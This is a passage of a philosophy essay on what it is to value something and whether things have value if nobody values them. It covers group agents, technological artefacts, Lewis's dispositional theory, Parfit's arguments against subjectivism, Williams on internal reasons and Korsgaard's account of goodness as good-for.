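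The trust acts and deliberates as if it valued the barn, but neither it nor the trustees have any feelings about the barn. A surface theorist who considers feelings essential would deny that the trust values the barn. Schwitzgebel could treat it as an in-between case. The trust fits Bratman's idea of a policy much better, because it has settled on treating the barn's needs as reasons.

On the layer account, the entry in the minutes that records the barn as worth preserving might be the required state. But the state has to be mental, so the entry qualifies only if the trust has a mind, as Pettit argues. He and Christian List developed the argument in *Group Agency* (2011). Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, object that the formal conditions List and Pettit rely on neither describe how groups make judgements nor provide a standard for how they should.

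Members can also manipulate the votes. A trustee who thinks the barn is beautiful but doesn't want to pay for it could vote that it is ugly. If one other trustee sincerely thinks it is ugly, the trust will reject it. Where this happens often, we will predict a group's decisions better by asking what its members want than by treating the group as an agent with values. But this problem doesn't arise when the trustees vote honestly and then keep to the result for twenty years.

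### Does a sea dike value safety?

*Can technology embody values?* (Kroes and van de Poel, 2014) argues that it can. One example is a sea dike, which embodies the value of safety because its builders designed it to protect people from floods and its design enables it to do so. The paper contrasts the dike with a knife, whose function is only to cut, whether someone uses it to make dinner or to commit murder.

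Van de Poel later applied the idea to AI systems. As the Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains, he thinks a system embodies a value only if its designers intend it to and people realise that value when they use the system properly. The second condition is needed because a system may fail to do what its designers hoped.

In *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, Klenk (2020) objects that explaining an artefact's values by its designers' intentions makes those values hard to discover and leaves no room for them to change. He proposes looking at which actions the artefact makes more likely. Suppose a council adds armrests to a park bench to help old people stand up, but the armrests also stop homeless people from lying down. Judged by intentions, the bench embodies only concern for old people, whereas on Klenk's view we also have to consider how it affects people who need somewhere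 to sleep.

Whichever view is right, embodying a value is different from valuing something. The dike holds back the sea, which is one thing a person who valued the town's safety might do, but it doesn't worry about storms or weigh the town's needs against anything else. A surface theorist would therefore deny that it values safety. A layer theorist would deny it too, because nothing in the dike represents safety as valuable. Carving "For the safety of the town" on its wall wouldn't change this, because the words would play no part in how the dike worked.

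A dike can embody a value that its maker doesn't hold. An engineer who cares only about his fee may still do an excellent job of designing a dike for safety, because that is what the town is paying for. The dike then embodies the value of safety, although it values nothing and its designer doesn't care whether the town floods.

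## Does anything have value if nobody values it?

The engineer who designed the dike may not care whether the town floods, but the people who live there do. Suppose instead that nobody had ever cared about anything. Would anything still have been worth caring about? Subjectivists say no, since they think things are valuable because people value them. Objectivists think certain things are valuable whether or not anyone values them, and that this is why people ought to value them.

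Korsgaard (1986), in *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, finds both subjectivism and objectivism about value attractive in some ways. Most good things are good because of what human beings are like. Beds, for example, would be pointless for creatures that never slept. If goodness had nothing to do with our needs and desires, it would be strangely lucky that we can care about it. But objectivists can more easily explain why people want things that aren't good and fail to care about things that are.

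### Being wrong about what is valuable

In *Normativity*, Parfit (2006) tells a story about a young Swiss guest of the philosopher Richard Hare. The guest had read a book by Camus and concluded in despair that nothing matters. Hare suggested that he ask what the word "matters" is for. Hare's answer was that people use it to express concern. Since the guest was plainly concerned about many things, Hare thought he could hardly mean what he said.

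This may have cheered the guest up, but it doesn't help if he was asking whether the things he cared about were worth caring about. According to the simplest form of subjectivism, that isn't a further question, because whatever a person values is valuable, at least to him.

If a thing is valuable whenever someone values it, it is very hard to be mistaken about what is valuable. Suppose a miser treasures worthless banknotes for twenty years, then concludes at seventy that he wasted those years. On this simple view he is wrong, because the notes were valuable for as long as he valued them.

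Spiteful pleasures are another difficulty for the subjectivist. If a man enjoys watching his neighbour fall off a ladder, a subjectivist can say that his pleasure is good but that the neighbour's broken leg outweighs it. But as Korsgaard points out, this gives a reason against the pleasure only when it comes at somebody's expense. If the man hears about the fall a week later and enjoys the news in private, his pleasure harms nobody, and the subjectivist has to count it as good.

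Subjectivists can easily explain mistakes about means. A thirsty man who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water, doesn't value bleach. Mistakes about ends are harder to explain. A woman might dream for years of living alone in a lighthouse, for its own sake, then move in and within a month see no value in it. She already knew all about the stairs, the weather and the distance to the nearest shop, but she had never really imagined what the life would be like.

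### What we would value if we imagined it fully

David Lewis's theory of value allows for this kind of mistake. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1999, first published in 1989), Lewis defines valuing as desiring to desire. He starts from the rough idea that values are what we are disposed to value, and refines it to say that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains that conditions are ideal when we are imaginatively acquainted with the thing.

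So the woman should picture a wet February in the lighthouse as fully as she can, including the silence at supper. If she would still want to want that life, it is a value; otherwise, she was already mistaken about it before she moved. Something can also be a value that nobody values yet, because nobody has properly imagined it.

Lewis called his theory "subjectivism with bells and whistles". Nolan describes two advantages of it. First, it explains why people are usually drawn to what they think valuable, since a person who wants to want something will tend to pursue it if her desires are in good order. Second, it requires only things we already believe in, because it reduces facts about value to facts about human psychology.

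Its main drawback is that people may be disposed to value different things. Suppose two sisters both imagine life in the lighthouse perfectly, and one would want to want it while the other wouldn't. If "we" means both of them, that life is not a value, even though the sister who prizes it is making no mistake. If each speaks only for herself, both are right when one calls it a good life and the other says it isn't, so they don't disagree. Nolan reports that who "we" are depends on how widely people share the relevant dispositions, and that in the extreme case a person who talks about value may be speaking only for himself. *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan, 2012) describes this lack of convergence as a recurring problem for theories of this kind.

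The sisters could accept the result, but it is harder to accept for a torturer who has imagined his victims' pain in every detail and still wants to want it. Lewis can't say that the torturer has overlooked anything, even if he can say that cruelty is not a value for us.

Lewis had a similar worry. He denied that his theory makes different things valuable whenever we are differently disposed, but admitted that "it comes too close for comfort". One could judge value by people's actual dispositions, so that cruelty would have been bad even if everyone had grown up loving it. But the people who loved it could likewise have judged value by their own dispositions.

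### Could reason make everyone agree?

Smith (1989), writing in the same symposium as Lewis, tried to remove this dependence on how people happen to be. He analyses a right act as one that the agent would want to perform if he deliberated according to valid principles of reason. One possible principle is that it is desirable to relieve someone's pain if you can, other things being equal. If that is valid, a man who knows he can relieve someone's pain but sees nothing desirable in doing so is reasoning badly. Smith compares him to someone who believes p and believes that p implies q, but doesn't believe q.

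He contrasts this with etiquette. People who care about table manners may avoid a man who doesn't, and say "he isn't one of us", without thinking he has made a mistake. Moral critics usually do think the torturer has made a mistake, and Smith's theory explains what it could be.

Lewis had already objected that calling the disposition to value the right things a part of rationality wouldn't help. His criticism is fair unless someone can show that the principle about pain is valid. A person who believes p and that p implies q, but doesn't believe q, is failing to follow his own beliefs through, whereas the torturer can follow all of his through. Smith grants that there may be no valid principles of this sort. In that case, he says, all claims about what is right are strictly false, unless we decide that rightness is something less than we took it to be.

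### Svavarsdóttir's objections to Lewis

Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, doubts that Lewis has captured what people ordinarily mean by value. Her first example is someone who cares a lot about keeping her surroundings clean and neat but doubts that this has much value. After imagining a spotless kitchen and a sticky one as vividly as possible, she might well still prefer the spotless one and still doubt that cleanliness has much value, though on Lewis's theory she would have nothing left to doubt.

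Lewis defended his theory by saying that we ignore the possibility that values differ from what we are disposed to value because there is no such possibility. He challenged anyone who disagrees to describe in detail a value that we aren't disposed to value. Svavarsdóttir answers that a religious believer could do this. The believer might say that humility is precious in God's eyes, but that human hearts are so damaged that no amount of imagining would bring us to prize it. The story may be false, but people understand it, which is hard to explain if "valuable" just means "what we would be disposed to value". She concludes that Lewis could still recommend his theory as an improvement on the ordinary concept of value.

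Svavarsdóttir also considers a "so what?" objection. Suppose the tidy woman wonders whether to keep spending her Saturdays scrubbing the floor. Learning how she would respond under ideal conditions only gives her another fact about herself, and she can ask why she should care about it. Svavarsdóttir suggests that Lewis's defenders should say that the point of asking is to do the imagining and responding herself. An oracle who told her the answer would then be as unwelcome as someone who names the murderer when she is on the first page of a thriller.

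This suits the question about Saturdays, but other questions less well. A doctor who must decide tonight whether a few more weeks of life are worth the pain to an unconscious patient wants the right answer and would be grateful to the oracle for it.

### Moore's unseen world

In *Principia Ethica*, Moore asked his readers to imagine two worlds that nobody has ever seen or ever will see. One is as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers and sunsets, and the other is a heap of filth. He thought it would be better for the beautiful one to exist. He was arguing against Henry Sidgwick, who held that nobody could reasonably aim to produce beauty in nature unless someone might contemplate it.

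The example is complicated because the reader has to picture the two worlds, and naturally prefers picturing the first. Someone who prefers the first world may be responding to how it would look to a visitor. By *Ethics* (1912), Moore himself had become more cautious, and thought it likely that nothing could be good in itself unless it included some consciousness.

Korsgaard adds that, for Moore, people cannot argue for intrinsic goodness but have to see it by intuition. If Sidgwick considered the unseen world and found no value in it, Moore could ask him to consider it again but could offer no evidence.

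### Agony, and agony on Tuesdays

The British philosopher Derek Parfit began with pain, about which people's intuitions differ less. According to a review of his *On What Matters* in *The New York Review of Books*, he thought that things are valuable whether or not we desire or value them, and that suffering is objectively bad.

His best-known argument concerns a person who doesn't care at all about agony that he will suffer in the future. As Edward sets it out, the argument has two premises:

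1. This person has a reason to avoid future agony.
2. If people have reason only to satisfy their present desires, he has no such reason.

It follows that people have reason to do more than satisfy their present desires. Parfit thought this argument decisive. In *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, Sobel (2011) accepts the first premise, so a subjectivist who agrees with him has to challenge the second.

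One way is to count future desires. The man will desperately want the agony to stop when it comes, and perhaps that already gives him a reason today. But future desires don't always seem to count. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit described a young Russian nobleman who will inherit a large estate and means to give the land to the peasants. He knows his ideals may fade with age. If his later desires counted as much as his present ones, he would already have a strong reason to keep the land for the selfish man he expects to become, and most people who share his ideals would deny that. A subjectivist could count future desires only when they are about how one feels at the time. This handles both cases, but she must then explain why feelings are special, and the obvious explanation is that agony is bad.

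*Reasons and Persons* also contains the stranger example of a man who cares about pleasure and pain in the ordinary way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows the operation will hurt more on Tuesday and that he is the one who will feel it, so he has no false beliefs to correct.

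Sharon Street replies that such a man would seem less absurd if we described him fully. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports that she distinguishes two ways of doing so. In one, his preferences change at midnight, and he spends Tuesday regretting that he arranged the operation. His earlier and later selves then work against each other. On Monday he might hide the painkillers so that nothing can interfere with his plan, and on Tuesday he might search the whole house for them.

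In the other case, he doesn't mind the pain even when Tuesday comes. He lies on the operating table and calmly says that he would hate this on any other day. But if he doesn't mind what he feels, it is doubtful that he is in agony, and if he isn't, there may be nothing wrong with his choice.

The first description makes the man easier to understand, because people at war often hurt each other without reasoning badly. But enemies are different people, and this man agrees on Monday that he himself will be lying there on Tuesday. The extra detail about painkillers doesn't make his indifference less odd.

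In a third version of the story, he might hate every minute of the operation and still be glad he chose it, as a runner might hate the last mile of a marathon and still be glad she entered. But the runner gets to finish a marathon, while he gets only pain that falls on a Tuesday.

Street can accept that the man's preference appals us, because we care about pain whatever day it comes. But she denies that he has made a mistake he could recognise from his own point of view. If Parfit is right that the man has made a mistake, we can describe it only as a failure to respond to how bad the pain will be, since it involves no false belief or inconsistency.

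Even if Parfit is right, he hasn't shown that Moore's unseen world has any value. Agony can't exist without someone who suffers it, and whoever suffers it dislikes it at the time. The examples suggest that a thing can matter to a person's life even if he doesn't care about it now, which is a much weaker claim than that things could matter if there were no minds at all.

### Owen Wingrave and the army

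Bernard Williams argued in 1979 that a person has a reason to do something only if he could decide to do it by deliberating soundly from what already motivates him. Philosophers call such reasons "internal", and Williams doubted that there are any others.

Williams's claim allows that people can be mistaken about their reasons. He imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. The man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, even if he thinks he does, because he wouldn't want to if he knew what it was. Williams also understood deliberation broadly, to include using one's imagination and working out what a vague aim amounts to. So the young man who decided that a good career meant joinery had a reason to train as a joiner before he knew it.

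Williams illustrated the disagreement with Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James. Owen comes from a long line of soldiers, and his family insist that he has a reason to join the army because honour and tradition require it. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist. If his family know this and still say that he has a reason, they must mean a reason that doesn't depend on his motives.

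Williams thought it unclear what an external reason could be. A reason has to be something a person could act on, so it must be able to explain what he does. Owen might enlist if he came to believe that he had a reason to. But his family can't mean only that, because he might also act on many foolish beliefs if he held them. They must mean that he would come to believe he had a reason, and be moved by it, if he thought about the matter correctly. If he could reach that point by reasoning from what he cares about now, the reason is internal after all. If he couldn't, Williams suspected that the family were bullying him.

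Williams thought we can still criticise a person who lacks the right motives. In a later example, a man treats his wife brutally and doesn't care. Williams accepted that we can call the man cruel and selfish and say that it would be much better if he were kinder. He denied only that we can always add that the man has a reason to be kinder.

Korsgaard replied in 1986 that the claim excludes less than it seems to, because what it excludes depends on what counts as sound deliberation. If the principle that Smith discusses is valid, anyone who reasons well will see something desirable in relieving pain, so the brutal husband could reach a reason to be kind whatever motives he starts with. Williams can't rule this out by saying that reasons must be able to motivate people, because a valid principle would motivate anyone insofar as he was rational. Williams's view has sceptical results only if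 Hume was right that reasoning can't produce new motives on its own, and Williams would have to argue for that separately.

John McDowell objected in 1995 that people can come to see a reason without deliberating their way to it. Someone who hears only noise in a string quartet may need years of listening, or a friend who loves it, before he can appreciate the music and think it was worth hearing all along. Owen might come to see the point of soldiering after a year in a regiment. But a year in a cult might also make him see the point of the cult. We already need a view about which life is worth living to say that one change improved his judgment and the other distorted it.

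Parfit (2001) distinguishes normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of an act, from motivating reasons, which are what move someone to act. A man who jumps into a canal because of a false belief has a motivating reason but no normative one. If he hasn't noticed that the canal is frozen, he has a normative reason not to jump, but it can't move him because he doesn't know about it. Williams could accept all this, since the man wants to avoid breaking his legs and would stay on the bank if he knew about the ice. They disagree about a person who knows every relevant fact and still doesn't care, such as a man who is indifferent to his future agony. Parfit thinks that the agony itself counts against the man's choice, and Williams would ask what it means to say so.

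Williams's claim is about what a particular person has reason to do, so one could accept it without being a subjectivist about value. Owen could admit that the army protects the country, that courage under fire is admirable, and that his ancestors' lives were worth living, and still have no reason to enlist. Similarly, the unseen planet might be beautiful and valuable even if it gives nobody a reason to do anything because nobody can reach it. Williams's claim would limit what can have value only if we define a valuable thing as one that everybody has reason to value. By that definition, the army could not be valuable unless Owen had some reason to value it.

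### What deserves to be valued

Some philosophers take a position between the two extremes by defining a good thing as one that it is fitting to value. On their view, nobody's actual attitude makes a thing good. A poem hidden in a drawer may deserve admiration even though nobody has read it. But we can't explain what its value is without mentioning admiration or some other way of valuing.

Jokes are a helpful comparison. A joke can be funny before anyone has heard it, and people can laugh at an unfunny joke because they are drunk or their boss told it. But it is hard to say what being funny is, other than deserving a laugh.

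The comparison also helps with a puzzle that Svavarsdóttir describes. People ask whether a thing has value to check whether they are right to care about it. But the standard way to find out is to understand what the thing is like and see whether one responds to it, so they seem to be using the attitude to test itself. Similarly, we find out whether a joke is funny by hearing it and noticing whether we laugh, but we still distrust the laugh if we have been drinking.

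One difficulty for these theories is the evil demon who threatens people unless they value him. Another is explaining what "deserving" means. In other work, Svavarsdóttir argues that anyone who has the concept of value must accept that what has value is worth valuing. In her view, a person who values something worth valuing has succeeded in directing her emotions and efforts. Svavarsdóttir doesn't take "worth valuing" to mean that we have a duty to value the thing, that our valuing it would be good, or that valuing it represents it correctly, as a true belief does.

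That fits ordinary cases well. A man who has never cared about orchids has not neglected a duty, and a woman who has devoted forty years to them may still have spent her time well. But it leaves open why devotion to orchids is a success and devotion to a collection of used envelopes is not. If the answer is that orchids are valuable, we are back to objectivism. If it is that people would respond favorably to them under good conditions, we are back to something like Lewis's theory.

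### Must the source of value have value itself?

Korsgaard also finds a middle position in Kant. On this view, an end is good if there is sufficient reason to bring it about. The reason begins with someone's needs or desires, as a subjectivist would expect, but it must also pass a test. For example, a subjectivist counts the spiteful man's private pleasure as good unless something outweighs it, while Korsgaard asks for a positive justification of the pleasure even when it does no harm.

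Her demand restarts the regress about where value comes from. If chocolate is good because the shopper wants it, we can ask why his wanting it should make it good. She argues that an end can be completely justified only if these questions reach something unconditionally good, and that this will be the source of the value of everything else.

She finds candidates for the source of value in both Aristotle and Kant. Aristotle asked what would make it worth being born, given disease, pain and storms, and quoted Anaxagoras's answer that one would choose life in order to understand the heavens and the order of the universe. She takes this to mean that contemplation gives the rest of life its worth. For Kant, the source is the good will. Because a good will has value unconditionally, a person who has one confers value on the things they choose. Each philosopher comes close to ruling out the other's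 candidate, so even if the argument proves that there must be a source, it doesn't establish what the source is.

It isn't obvious that whatever confers value must have value itself. A fire has to be hot to heat a pan, but a registrar doesn't have to be married to marry a couple. If valuing makes things valuable in the way that a registrar makes people married, then chocolate can be good because people want it, even if their wanting it is neither good nor bad.

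A Kantian can answer that a person who confers value, like a registrar, needs authority that comes from somewhere. A sunflower turns towards the sun without making the sun good, so a person's choice must be special in some way. It is reasonable to ask for an explanation of this, but authority is different from value. The law gives a drunken and incompetent registrar as much authority as a good one. A subjectivist can say that people's choices make things valuable because "valuable" is a word for what people would choose, not for what sunflowers turn towards.

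Korsgaard's argument works better against someone who already believes that his ends are good because he chooses them. He should explain what gives his choices this power, and it would be odd for him to add that he is worthless. But many people don't think of their ends this way. A man who despises himself may love his garden, and if we ask why it is worth tending, he will talk about the roses. He chose to grow them because he thinks they are beautiful, and he doesn't believe his choice made them worth growing. Korsgaard has to convince him that the roses' worth comes from him before she can show that he is committed to his own worth.

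She also says only that the regress must stop *if* complete justification is possible, and a follower of Hume can deny that it is. On this view, the shopper wants chocolate and eats it even though nothing further makes his wanting authoritative.

### Good for someone

In *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, a 2025 manuscript, Korsgaard starts instead with what is good for living creatures. She argues that everything good is good for someone, by which she mainly means a human being or another animal. In her view, goodness is a relation between a thing and a creature, so it came into existence with life.

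Moore had tried to explain "good for her" in terms of "good". He said it could mean only that something is good and she has it, or that it is good that she has it. Korsgaard replies to the first suggestion that if a carrot were simply a good thing, it would be good for a cat to have one, but carrots are good for rabbits and not for cats because of what rabbits need. Friendship is likewise good for people because of what they need, and would do little for a solitary animal such as a tortoise, though she admits in a footnote that a tortoise named Mzee befriended an orphaned hippopotamus. As for the second suggestion, if we ask why it is good that a woman has friends, the natural answer is that it is good for her, which is the idea Moore was trying to explain.

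On this view, a thing can be good even if nobody values it. Lemon juice was good for sailors with scurvy before anyone knew it was. But Korsgaard calls something good without qualification only if it is an end that we judge worth bringing about and can bring about by acting rightly. An assassin's steady aim would be good for the assassin, but not good in this sense. Only agents make that judgement, so on her account unqualified good requires both creatures for whom things can be good and agents who ask what to aim at.

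The theories give different answers about two things that nobody values. One is a friendship that would suit a hermit, although neither he nor anyone else wants him to have it. The other is Moore's beautiful world.

| What makes a thing valuable | Is the hermit's friendship valuable? | Is the unseen world valuable? |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody values it | No | No |
| We would value it if we fully imagined it | Yes, if we would | Yes, if we would |
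| It is good in itself, as Moore believed in 1903 | Yes | Yes |
| It deserves to be valued | Yes, if it does | Yes, if it does |
| It is good for someone | Yes, if it suits his nature | No |

Korsgaard accepts two consequences that she calls "perhaps even wildly counterintuitive". The first is that we can't add up what is good for different people. Suppose Adam and Bella each have 6 units of happiness. If we give some of Adam's chocolate to Bella, he drops to 5 and she rises to 9. The total rises from 12 to 14, but nobody enjoys the total. The change is better for Bella and worse for Adam, and in Korsgaard's view that is all we can say. She therefore agrees with John Taurek that, if we can save either one stranger or five others, the larger number isn't in itself a reason to save the five, a choice Taurek would make by tossing a coin.

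Korsgaard also denies that there are impersonal goods, which would be good without being good for anyone in particular. She imagines a world where everyone has enough to eat and lives under a decent government, and another where too many people fight over too little. The two worlds have entirely different inhabitants, so neither is better for any particular person. She says that if we simply compare them as imaginary worlds, neither is better.

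She thinks we can compare them only by asking which we ought to create if we could. Anyone who creates living beings owes them as good a world as he can make, whoever they turn out to be. The first world is therefore better for "whoever gets created". We owe things even to people we can identify only by their relation to us. A woman who childproofs her house before she becomes pregnant does it for her child, whoever that turns out to be.

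The answer doesn't work so well if one of the worlds is empty. Suppose the only creatures a creator can make would live in agony from birth to death. Surely he should make nothing. But the empty world is not better for whoever gets created, because nobody gets created in it. And he could make the creatures without breaking the duty that Korsgaard describes, as long as he made their world as good as he could.

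Korsgaard could add a duty not to create beings whose lives would be terrible. He would then wrong the creatures by making them, but would wrong nobody if he didn't make them. That seems right, and it explains his choice by what would be bad for someone. But it also means he should choose the empty world even though it is better for nobody, so she would have to give up the idea that whatever is better must be better for someone.
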